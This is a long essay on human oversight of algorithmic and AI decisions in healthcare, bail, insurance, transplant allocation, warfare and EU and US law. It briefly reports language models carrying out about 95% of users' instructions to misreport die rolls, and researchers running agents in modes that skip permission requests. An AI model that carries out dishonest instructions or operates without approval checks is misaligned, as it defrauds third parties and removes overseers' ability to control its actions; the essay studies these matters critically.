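Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Atria Dawn*, tried to measure this split while developing their own AI model. Participants reported that AI had proposed about 65% of the methods and settings, while people made 85.5% of the final choices. These figures are weak evidence of human control because the developers were describing their own work from memory, with no published check on their answers, and choosing a training method is very different from choosing a patient. A less flattering admission is easier to believe: many of the researchers ran their agents in modes that skip permission requests because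 waiting for approvals stalled long jobs, and nobody had deliberately decided how much authority the agents should have.

### Vague instructions and dishonesty

A sign-off comes at the end of a process that usually starts with somebody's instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, tested whether people behave less honestly when a machine does the work. Participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earned four extra cents.

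In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train it, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | about 75% |
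| By choosing example data | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | about 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern. To cheat by writing a rule, a person has to spell out the lie ("if it is a 2, report 6"). With the dial, they can ask for profit without spelling out a lie, which Köbis and colleagues think makes cheating feel less wrong.

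In later experiments, people wrote their instructions, as they do with chatbots. About a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, and in the die-roll task people did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other humans to. Human and machine agents differed more in how often they obeyed. Across the die-roll task and a tax game where the tax went to the Red Cross, human agents carried out only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' cheating the most, though it usually did not stop all of it. Newer models may behave differently.

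These were games for pennies, and lying about a die roll is plainly wrong, while the right choice between patients is usually less clear. The percentages therefore don't show how many insurers or officers would act badly, but the effect of a vague goal may carry over. A manager who would never write "stop paying for Mrs Jones while she still can't walk" might be comfortable asking a system to "reduce unnecessary days". The human agents' refusals matter too. When an organisation needs employees to carry out a harmful instruction, each of them has a chance to refuse. Most of those chances disappear if software does the work and one person approves the results in bulk.

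### Making review count

Human review can be worthwhile even if people are no more accurate than machines, because reviewers make different mistakes and can learn things that never entered the database. Officials did so when they discovered how an analyst had produced the report on the Chinese ship. Reviewers can also refuse, and a patient can ask a doctor for her reasons and argue with them. An organisation has to design for these advantages and then check that it is getting them.

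One common proposal is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with an algorithm, and calls it promising. But doctors in both the CORA and tumour-cell studies recorded their judgement first and still abandoned right answers, though the record made it possible to count those changes. Recording first also helps with shortlists, since a doctor who must name her own candidate for the bed before she sees the software's two might name Daniel.

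Organisations can also measure overrides, provided they find out who was right. Suppose a hospital's tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects 60. If she rejects 20 of the wrong ones and 40 good ones, the final number of errors is 70, which is 20 more than if the hospital had accepted every recommendation. Her override rate alone would still look like healthy independence. Some regulators' guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the review is a formality. That is a sensible reason to investigate, but a quota for disagreement would just produce more bad overrides.

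The effort of disagreeing also affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation but not to accept one. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes reviewers more likely to accept the recommendation. Asking for a one-line reason in both cases would remove much of the imbalance.

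A more direct test is to insert known errors. The mammogram experiment did this with its 12 wrong suggestions and revealed a weakness that would not have shown in the radiologists' ordinary results. A hospital could put invented cases with wrong recommendations into a doctor's queue and withdraw them before anyone acted on them. It would need many such cases, because a doctor who catches 12 out of 20 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The planted errors also have to be rare, or reviewers will be more alert than usual. The experiment shows that such a test can expose over-reliance, but it does not show that routine testing would reduce it.

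All these methods work best where there is a right answer. A hospital can plant a wrong dose or a missed tumour and see who notices. It can test a decision about whether Ruth, Maria or Daniel should have the bed this way only after it has chosen a principle that makes one answer wrong. Until then, it can check at most whether the doctor saw all three names and gave a reason of her own.

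## Should some judgements about human life be reserved for people?

A hospital that has agreed to save as many years of life as possible can use software to work out that Daniel should get the last intensive-care bed. It could also let a model pick a patient without any such agreement and without anyone signing off on the choice. Many people feel that this would wrong all three patients even if the model picked well, though they disagree about why. Some think certain judgements inherently belong to people. Others care more that someone can answer for the result. A long line of research on prediction challenges both views, suggesting that the decision should go to the person or the model, whichever makes fewer mistakes. Some designers of medical AI would instead build software that helps people work out what they value and leaves the decision to them.

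### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. Its DOCTOR script imitated a psychotherapist by turning parts of what users typed into questions. It understood nothing, and he was startled by how quickly people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do certain tasks, however well they might do them. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) thought that even readers who were not alarmed by the book could use it to sharpen their moral criteria.

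Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes the book's central distinction: "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". Deciding, in this sense, is calculation. Once a hospital has a list of patients, an aim and a way to measure progress towards it, anyone who calculates correctly will reach the same answer. Choosing comes earlier, when people use their judgement to settle what to aim for. Software that ranks Ruth, Maria and Daniel by life-years gained is deciding, after people have chosen to put life-years ahead of lives saved.

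In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum replied to a founder of AI research who had reviewed the book harshly. He wrote that he saw no way to set a limit on a computer's intelligence, and denied that he meant computers would never be clever enough, as critics often assumed. He argued that a computer learns about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human concerns. A computer might therefore reach "correct" verdicts in court, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

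McCarthy could not see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that the harm a treatment does matters too. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. Unlike the argument about judges, this one includes a prediction about the effect on patients. Researchers could look for that effect by asking people who confide in chatbots how they have come to see themselves, and it might turn out to be small.

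### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) try to explain why so many people recoil from autonomous weapons. They argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a machine cannot reproduce it. This argument is somewhat weaker now that developers can train language models on examples without writing down the rules. But they also argue that moral judgement requires abilities such as moral imagination, or the capacity to perceive a fact as a moral consideration, and training on examples does not obviously produce those abilities.

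Their other objection would apply even to a machine that always did what a good soldier would do. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a particular ethnicity, but who obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets, as a good soldier would. Most people would still be reluctant to send him, and the obvious explanation is that he acts for terrible reasons. They object to the machine because, in their view, it has no good reasons for what it does, even though it has no bad ones.

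The example shows that motives matter when we judge the soldier. It is less clear that they matter to the enemy he lawfully kills, who was liable to attack and is dead whatever the soldier's motives. If a machine mistook far fewer civilians for fighters than human soldiers do, an army that used soldiers instead would struggle to justify the additional deaths to the victims' families by saying that its soldiers had meant well. The objection is more convincing as one consideration against such weapons than as a decisive one.

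Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, makes a related argument about respect. In his 2016 article *Robots and Respect*, he accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is better than its critics admit. But he thinks soldiers owe an enemy a minimum of respect as a fellow human being, and fail to show it when they leave the killing to a robot. He concedes that this argument is strongest if we regard the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a means by which soldiers kill, then whether its use is disrespectful depends partly on convention. The disrespect may still be serious, since violating customs for treating the dead can be a real wrong even though those customs are also conventional.

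Sparrow objects to some weapons that select their own targets more than others. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he finds it hard to worry much about modern anti-tank mines that can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle. A Russian drone reportedly killed three civilians in Ukraine after homing in on gas tanks at a service station, but Sparrow doubts that it was fully autonomous, because somebody had decided to attack gas tanks, picked the station and fired. He is troubled that militaries are handing more and more decisions about targets to machines.

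### Someone who can answer for the result

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does if they could have predicted and controlled it. Matthias argued that when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its manufacturer and operator may both be unable to predict its behaviour, so blaming either would be unfair.

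In a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*, Sparrow considered who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon killed soldiers who had surrendered. Blaming the programmers might be unfair if they had warned that it could choose the wrong target. The commander sent the weapon, but the more autonomous it is, the less his orders determine what it does. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths, and that fighting a war justly requires somebody who can be.

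The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* questions whether blaming a machine is pointless. Any robot that has to tell combatants from civilians will sometimes make mistakes, so a useful one should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. This ability would make the robot easier to correct, but it sounds more like training than punishment, and it would leave a grieving family with nobody who could regret what happened.

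A better reply is that the commander is often responsible. An officer who fires inaccurate artillery at a town cannot predict where each shell will land, but he knows roughly how widely they scatter and is responsible for firing them. An officer who uses a system knowing that it wrongly marks one person in ten has likewise accepted those errors. The responsibility gap exists only where nobody could have known the error rate, and in that case an army has good reason not to deploy the system. A legislature can also assign liability in advance, as it can for the owners of dangerous animals.

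Paying compensation is different from giving an explanation. Berry quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 warning that people have no basis for challenging a machine's output when no human is responsible for it. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has since argued that people have a right to an explanation because they need one to advocate for themselves. For example, if an insurer tells a patient that her cover ends on Friday because a model predicted a 17-day stay, she has nothing to dispute. If the insurer tells her that her cover is ending because it believes she can climb stairs, she can reply that she can't.

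Software could produce the sentence about the stairs. To justify reserving the decision for a person, defenders of this view also need to argue that she is owed a listener who can recognise when her answer is good and has the authority to change the outcome. For decisions by the state, they can add that officials get their power from the law and can lose it, which gives citizens some control over the people who detain them or refuse them care.

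### Letting performance decide

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions about people made by clinicians, who weighed the evidence in their heads, with predictions made by feeding the evidence into a simple statistical formula. He found about 20 studies that allowed a comparison, and in all but one the formula did at least as well. He later pointed out that shoppers don't estimate their bill by looking at the heap of groceries, because they know that people are bad at adding by eye. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in only 6–16%.

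Supporters of this position can argue that it also rests on respect for the people affected. A defendant who is jailed because a judge misread him loses weeks of his life, however thoughtful the judge seemed.

The best-known modern evidence is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. When police in New York City arrest someone, a judge decides whether the person waits for trial at home or, in effect, in jail. The law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers had records of about 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or sex.

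The researchers couldn't know whether a defendant whom the judge jailed would have come back to court. To get around this, they relied on two facts: the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, while strict judges release 80 of 100 similar ones, and 12 of those 80 fail to appear. The researchers know how the lenient judges' 90 behaved after release, so they can have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of them to jail. If only eight of the remaining 80 failed to appear, the algorithm has done better than the strict judges with the same number of people in jail. For their headline figures, the researchers also estimated how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

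Those figures were a 24.7% fall in failures to appear with no change in the number of people in jail, or a 41.9% fall in the number in jail with no increase in failures to appear. The study calls failures to appear "crime", which could mislead readers about the first result, though the simulated policy also reduced rearrests. The table converts the percentages into rough numbers per 1,000 defendants.

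| Who decides | In jail before trial | Fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | about 260 | about 110 |
| Algorithm, with as many people in jail | about 260 | about 83 |
| Algorithm, with as many failures to appear | about 150 | about 110 |

Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released did not return to court. It is hard to attribute these decisions to wisdom that the algorithm lacked.

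All of this was a simulation, and no judge used the algorithm to decide a case. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores at bail hearings. A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson found that releases there rose only slightly, and that the rise faded as judges returned to their old habits. It also found that missed court dates and crime before trial went up. Judges may also have cared about things the algorithm didn't predict, such as whether a defendant would lose his job. Critics of predictive optimisation would add that the simulation compared only jail and release, and left out alternatives such as court-date reminders and bus fares.

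The city would also have to choose a threshold, as the second and third rows of the table show. With the same predictions, it could have about 27 fewer missed court dates, about 110 fewer people in jail, or something in between. The city can decide who should forecast by comparing performance, but that comparison can't determine which of these results it should prefer.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In a 2020 article he examined possible grounds for one, including accuracy, participation and the giving of reasons, and found that none supports it in all cases. Human decision-makers are also opaque and biased, and they too judge individuals by what they believe about groups. People are also involved in every machine decision, because they choose the data and the goal. He suggests that a right to a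 "well-calibrated machine decision" would often serve people better.

Huq's proposal is a persuasive answer to the claim that humans are always preferable. But calibration does not determine the decision threshold, so the proposal works best alongside a public procedure for setting it.

### Helping people work out what they value

Doctors often have to decide whether to try to resuscitate a patient who can no longer say what she wants. Her advance care plan, if she has one, may be years out of date, and a relative who speaks for her may be wrong about her wishes. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that such proxies misstate patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

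Sim and colleagues, at two universities in Singapore, built an AI agent on GPT-4o and asked 15 people aged 40 and over to train it to speak for them. Each person set out their preferences and then decided, for five situations, whether to attempt resuscitation if the heart stopped. The situations ranged from a treatable infection to incurable cancer with a year or two to live to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing over what to do. The agent's choices matched the participants' 86.7% of the time, which would be 65 out of 75 decisions if everyone completed all five.

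Comparing this with the relatives' record of about two in three would be unfair, because the agent had just heard from the person it was speaking for, who was there to check its answers. If most people want resuscitation after an infection and refuse it in their last weeks, an agent could also match them often without having learned anything about them as individuals. Researchers could test the agent better by comparing it with a rule that gives everyone the most common answer, and then asking the same people again a year later.

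The roles participants wanted the agent to play are more informative. Some saw it as a way to draw out their preferences or rehearse situations they had never thought about. Others wanted it to defend their wishes if their family quarrelled, or to act as their proxy with a human approving its decisions. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that learns about a person over years and speaks up for them in conversations about their care. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to speak for them, so their alternative to the agent might be a stranger.

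These roles differ greatly in authority. While the patient is awake, she can correct an agent that has misunderstood her, but once she is unconscious, nobody in the room can check the claims it makes about her values when it advocates for her. A hospital could approve the tool as an aid to reflection, and staff could later start asking it for the answer without any change to the software.

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, want something similar for doctors. They call "decision support" a misnomer for most current tools, which give the doctor a finished conclusion that competes with her own judgement. Their main example is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors find hard to recognise. A child who is getting worse and a child who is recovering can have identical readings at a given moment,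 so a tool that uses only those readings will make the same prediction for both. Sokol and colleagues would prefer tools that track how a patient is changing and help the doctor avoid common errors, such as clinging to her first impression. Such a tool might show her which test result fits her diagnosis worst.

Their article is a proposal and reports no trial results. A tool that chooses which evidence to highlight can steer a doctor almost as strongly as one that recommends a decision. Questions about values can also steer patients. An agent that asks a patient about being a burden before it asks about her grandchildren may end up with a different plan than if it had asked in the reverse order.

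This approach also offers little guidance on conflicts between people. After a long and helpful conversation, Ruth, Maria and Daniel might each know exactly what they value and still all want the bed.

### Can a correct decision wrong someone?

If two patients have equal claims to a kidney and the hospital draws lots, the loser has no obvious complaint, even though a random draw involves no understanding of either patient. So a lack of understanding at the moment of decision can't be enough to wrong a person. The hospital can defend the lottery because people there considered the two claims and decided to give them equal chances.

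Now suppose the hospital asks a language model instead, and it happens to pick the same patient a careful committee would have. The patient who loses out can reasonably object that nobody considered his claim. His complaint is against the people who run the hospital, and he could make the same complaint about a doctor who chose on a whim. This supports Purves and colleagues' view that reasons matter, but it also suggests that the reasons may be those of the people who designed the procedure, and that whoever applies it need not weigh them again each time.

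For some decisions, an accurate result is not enough, because a human attitude is part of what the person is supposed to receive. A criminal sentence sets a number of years but also expresses a community's condemnation, which a computer's output does not do even if the number is right. Weizenbaum thought much the same of therapy, where being understood by someone is arguably part of the treatment. A man with chest pain, however, mostly wants the fastest correct diagnosis, whether it comes from a person or a machine. The stakes are therefore a poor guide to which decisions should be reserved for people, since a heart attack may matter more to him than a short prison sentence would. Killing in war is hard to classify, and Sparrow and his critics disagree largely about whether an enemy is owed anything beyond an accurate application of the rules.

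### Do people give the reasons they owe?

Juries in Britain and America send people to prison without giving reasons. Bail hearings in many American courts last a few minutes. Kleinberg and colleagues' method worked only because similar defendants had different chances of release depending on which judge was on duty. No judge would give that as a reason for detaining someone. Even a sincere explanation can be mistaken. The judge who sentenced Paul Zilly to two years in prison later concluded that he would have given a shorter sentence without the COMPAS score.

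Defenders of human judgement can say that these failures break a standard, and that having the standard is useful. An appeal court can send a case back if the judge's reasons make no sense. A lawyer can cross-examine an expert. Juries are the awkward exception, but their legitimacy comes from having ordinary members of the public reach the verdict.

Decisions made by simple formulas are easier to explain than people tend to expect. If a court adds two points for an earlier missed hearing and one for being under 25, it can give a complete and true explanation of the score. Nobody can guarantee that of a judge's explanation, or of a language model's, since a model can write a plausible justification that had little to do with its answer. Requiring reasons is therefore an argument for using some machines over some people. It is also an argument for preferring a patient doctor with time to listen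 over any formula, because she can change her mind when she hears a fact the formula leaves out.

Meehl himself allowed for this with what psychologists call the broken-leg case. A formula may predict very reliably that a professor will go to the cinema on Tuesday, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg that morning should ignore it. In practice, people make such exceptions too often, overriding good predictions because of facts that turn out not to matter.

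### Organs by published formula

In the early 1960s a hospital in Seattle had far more patients with kidney failure than dialysis machines. It asked seven anonymous volunteers, including a minister, a banker and a housewife, to choose whom to treat. *Life* magazine reported in 1962 that they considered factors such as income, education, marriage and occupation. The volunteers were human, they deliberated and they took the task seriously, but patients they turned down had no rule to point to and did not know the volunteers' names.

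Transplant authorities have since moved to formulas. From 2005 the United States ranked most patients waiting for lungs by a score that used two predictions, the number of days a patient would live over the next year with a transplant and the number without one. Before rescaling it to run from 0 to 100, the calculation was

score = days with transplant − 2 × days without

The network's score takes the number of days a patient is expected to live with a transplant and subtracts twice the number expected without one. Subtracting that number once would measure only the benefit of the transplant, so the second subtraction gives extra weight to urgency. Suppose one patient would live 50 days without new lungs and 200 with them, and another would live 150 days without and 320 with. The second would gain 170 days and the first only 150, but the first gets the lungs because their score is 100 and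 the second's is 20. Statisticians can improve the predictions, but the network's published decision to double the days without a transplant is a judgement about what matters.

In 2023 the network replaced this score with a broader one. Urgency and survival after the transplant now count for 25% each. Another 25% covers access, mostly extra priority for children, while 15% goes to patients who are hard to match for biological reasons and 10% to efficiency, such as how far the lungs must travel. Before fixing the weights, the network asked patients, doctors and others to compare these aims, and invited public comment. Within months it found that people with blood type O were getting fewer transplants than it had intended, and changed the points.

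People who hold any of the four positions can accept much of this. In Weizenbaum's terms, people chose and the machine only decides. Somebody can answer for the weights, and researchers can measure whether patients live longer. The public consultation also helped people work out what they valued, although it involved no AI. By contrast, nobody voted on how much weight the language models that picked kidney patients should give to drinking.

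A published rule can still be flawed. Since 2018 Britain has offered many donated livers to the patient expected to gain the most, but the formula counts only the next five years. For example, a 30-year-old might be expected to live three of those years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, while a 65-year-old might be expected to live two without and 4.2 with. The older patient would get priority, with a gain of 2.2 years against 1.6, even though the younger one might have gone on to gain another thirty. In 2024 several critics of predictive optimisation, among them Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that the five-year limit systematically disadvantages younger patients. The formula had been in use for years before this drew much public attention, since few patients can see how a cut-off in a survival model affects them. But because the rule was published, critics could identify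 the flaw exactly, which nobody could have done with the preferences of seven anonymous volunteers.

A formula for ranking transplant patients also fits some of them badly, and people still have a role in those cases. American doctors can ask a review board for a higher score if a patient's illness is more dangerous than the formula suggests. This is a reasonable way to handle exceptions, because the doctor has to make the case to colleagues and the request leaves a record. Discretion with fewer checks has a worse history. The New York Times reported in 2025 that officials had skipped patients on the waiting lists in nearly 20% of American transplants from deceased donors the year before, about six times as often as a few years earlier. Some of those responsible said they were rushing to place organs that might otherwise go to waste. That is sometimes true, but the patients they skipped would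 usually never find out.

The formula ranks only patients on the list. Hospitals decide whom to add, and they consider whether a patient has relatives to look after her at home and can pay for the drugs she will need for the rest of her life. Much of that judgement is still private, and a patient who is never listed has no score to dispute.

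## How can a tool's limits be set and enforced?

Transplant authorities wrote down what their formulas were for. The hospital with the deterioration software had no such document, so its staff broke no rule when they began giving the last bed to whoever ranked highest. A rule could have restricted what the software could be used for, limited how far its output could determine what happened to a patient, or reserved the decision about the bed for a doctor. The vendor or the hospital could also have set limits in a contract or in the software.

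| Limit | What triggers it | Who checks | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A provider offers a system for a listed use, or someone changes its use | The provider, then regulators | Keep the description and let the practice change |
| Effect | The output largely determines what happens to a person | Regulators and courts, often after a complaint | Add a few overrides that change little |
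| Reserved decision | Someone makes a particular decision, such as refusing treatment | Regulators who can inspect the files | Have a person sign what the software decided |
| Supplier's or user's own rule | Someone goes beyond a contract, a permission or an approved scope | The supplier, the organisation or the software | Change supplier, or widen the approval |

### Limits by purpose

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An annex lists high-risk uses, including deciding who gets public benefits, scoring people's credit and triaging emergency patients. A provider, usually the company that developed the system, must manage its risks, test it and document it before selling it for one of these uses. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems* explains that providers must describe the intended purpose consistently in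 all their materials, and cannot avoid the high-risk classification with a disclaimer or a narrow description.

The Act exempts some systems that only help with the paperwork. The European Commission's *Article 6* lists four kinds of task that can qualify:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improving something that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, for example to flag a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews the result
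- preparing material for an assessment, which, according to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers indexing, searching and translation.

The exemption also requires that the system pose no significant risk of harm, including "by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It never covers a system that profiles people.

The hospital's summary of a patient's notes could count as preparation, at least while the doctor also reads the notes. But scoring how likely a patient is to deteriorate is profiling, because it uses personal data to evaluate someone's health. If the hospital's use is on the list, the tool loses the exemption when it starts scoring patients, the second of its four jobs, before it is used to rank them for a bed.

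Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, which the law firm Freshfields describes as one they "self-declare". They must document their reasoning, but they have a commercial interest in finding their own product harmless, and a regulator may not look at the document until something has gone wrong. The draft guidelines do close one loophole, in which a company could split a benefits decision among ten AI agents and call each one's work procedural. Freshfields explains that agents working together count as part of the high-risk system, except for any component that is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose.

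Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose after the sale so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the housing officer's employer officially adopted its writing assistant to rank families for social housing, it would have to test and document the assistant as if it had built it, which few housing offices could do. This should discourage employers from openly repurposing the tool. It is much less likely to stop individual officers from pasting in applications, because no change has been announced and the employer may not know about it.

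Article 14 also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it. The article sets no minimum time for reviewing a case, and experiments with doctors suggest that being able to override a tool does not ensure that people override it well.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could use a system like Maven without meeting any of these requirements. The civilian duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. There is no record yet of whether they prevent scope creep.

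### Limits by effect

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits automated decisions according to their effect on people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having software produce a score and another organisation make the decision.

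The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

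The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it in dealing with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried about a gap in people's rights. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

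The ruling doesn't ban such scores. The law allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

Suppose a European city buys scores from a company to help decide who gets home care, and its caseworkers follow the score in 97 of every 100 cases. The court's finding about "almost all" cases concerned what happened to people with low scores, which this overall rate doesn't show. Two offices could both follow the score in 97 of every 100 cases and still treat those people quite differently.

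| | Low score, refused | Low score, approved | High score, approved | High score, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern office | 10 | 0 | 87 | 3 |
| Southern office | 7 | 3 | 90 | 0 |

The northern office refuses everyone with a low score, which closely resembles the banks' practice. The southern office approves three of the ten, so the city could argue more convincingly there that its caseworkers make the decisions. The court set no percentage at which a score counts as a decision.

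Caseworkers can also agree with a score without relying on it. Those in the northern office might have refused the same ten people without seeing any scores. The city could test this by hiding the scores in a random sample of cases. If caseworkers then refused only 60% of low-scoring applicants instead of all of them, the score would be changing the result for about four in ten.

If the city calculated the scores itself, the ruling would apply less directly, because the court was concerned about a gap between two organisations. A judge would have to decide whether the decision is still "solely" automated when a caseworker almost always follows the score. The ruling's logic favours the applicant but doesn't settle that question.

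An organisation could try to evade the test by telling staff to overturn a few low scores each month. A regulator might notice if it asked for the reasons behind those overrides, and the CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Enforcement can be slow, however. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the regulator in October 2018, but the court did not explain what the law meant until December 2023, and the case then had to return to Germany. The ruling is good evidence that judges will consider how a decision is made in practice, as well as who is formally responsible for it. To find out whether it changed lending, researchers would need to check whether people with low scores now get more loans or better explanations.

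### Decisions reserved for people

A law can also bar software from making a particular decision, whatever the software is for. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, does this for health insurers that the state regulates. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary, and software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Any tool an insurer uses in these reviews must draw on the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only on group data.

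Because the law also bans delay, it covers more than who signs a denial. An insurer's software might break it by sending requests flagged as unnecessary to a slower queue, even if it refused nothing. The law also lets state officials inspect the tools. But it sets no minimum time for a doctor's review, so if Cigna's doctors really did deny claims at one a second, an insurer could argue that a licensed physician had made each of those decisions too. The law also leaves many Californians unprotected, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage and employers that pay for their workers' care directly.

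Similar federal rules have applied to Medicare Advantage since 2024. An insurer must base its decision on the patient's own medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, and a suitable health professional must review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In a February 2024 memo, the agency that runs Medicare gave an example very close to nH Predict. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, but it may not end the care because of that prediction alone.

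These rules forbid what the Lokken plaintiffs say happened to them, mostly before the rules took effect. But the rules do not seem to have been enough to make refusals reliable. Insurers reversed nearly all of the nursing-facility refusals of June 2024 when patients appealed, and those refusals came about six months after the rules took effect. Nobody has shown that software caused them, but insurers were by then required to consider each patient individually.

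Governments have spent more than a decade at the United Nations in Geneva discussing limits on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. An opinion article carried by Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine site, reports that 128 governments met in early September 2026 to approve a report that could form the basis for a treaty. Its writer accuses American and Russian lawyers of working together to weaken a provision that would require people to review targets developed by AI before a strike. He also complains that the report covers war but not repression. Egypt's president fell in 2011 after his army refused to fire on protesters, which autonomous weapons could not have done.

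The article is one critic's account of a negotiation. The United States and Russia have long argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons, and supporters of automation can add that a machine may be safer than a frightened or vengeful soldier. The article quotes an Israeli soldier who said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than someone who had lost a friend two days earlier.

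According to the writer, the talks focus on fully autonomous weapons and give little attention to software that picks targets for ordinary bombs. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not cover Lavender, because an officer approved each name. A requirement for human review might cover it if the requirement specified what the officer had to examine, so weakening that provision would matter a great deal. The talks have not yet produced a treaty to enforce.

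### When the supplier sets the limit

A supplier can still refuse to allow a use that the law leaves open. Anthropic tried this with the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War. The department had been using a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the usage policy allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

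In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not been written with AI's capabilities in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

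Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called these concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. A serious argument for his position is that voters can remove a government whose conduct of a war they dislike, but they can't remove Anthropic's management. Commanders also need to know that a system will work when they rely on it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

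That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and both sides agreed the department could do so, but the government went much further. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The department also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Three days earlier, Hegseth had warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security.

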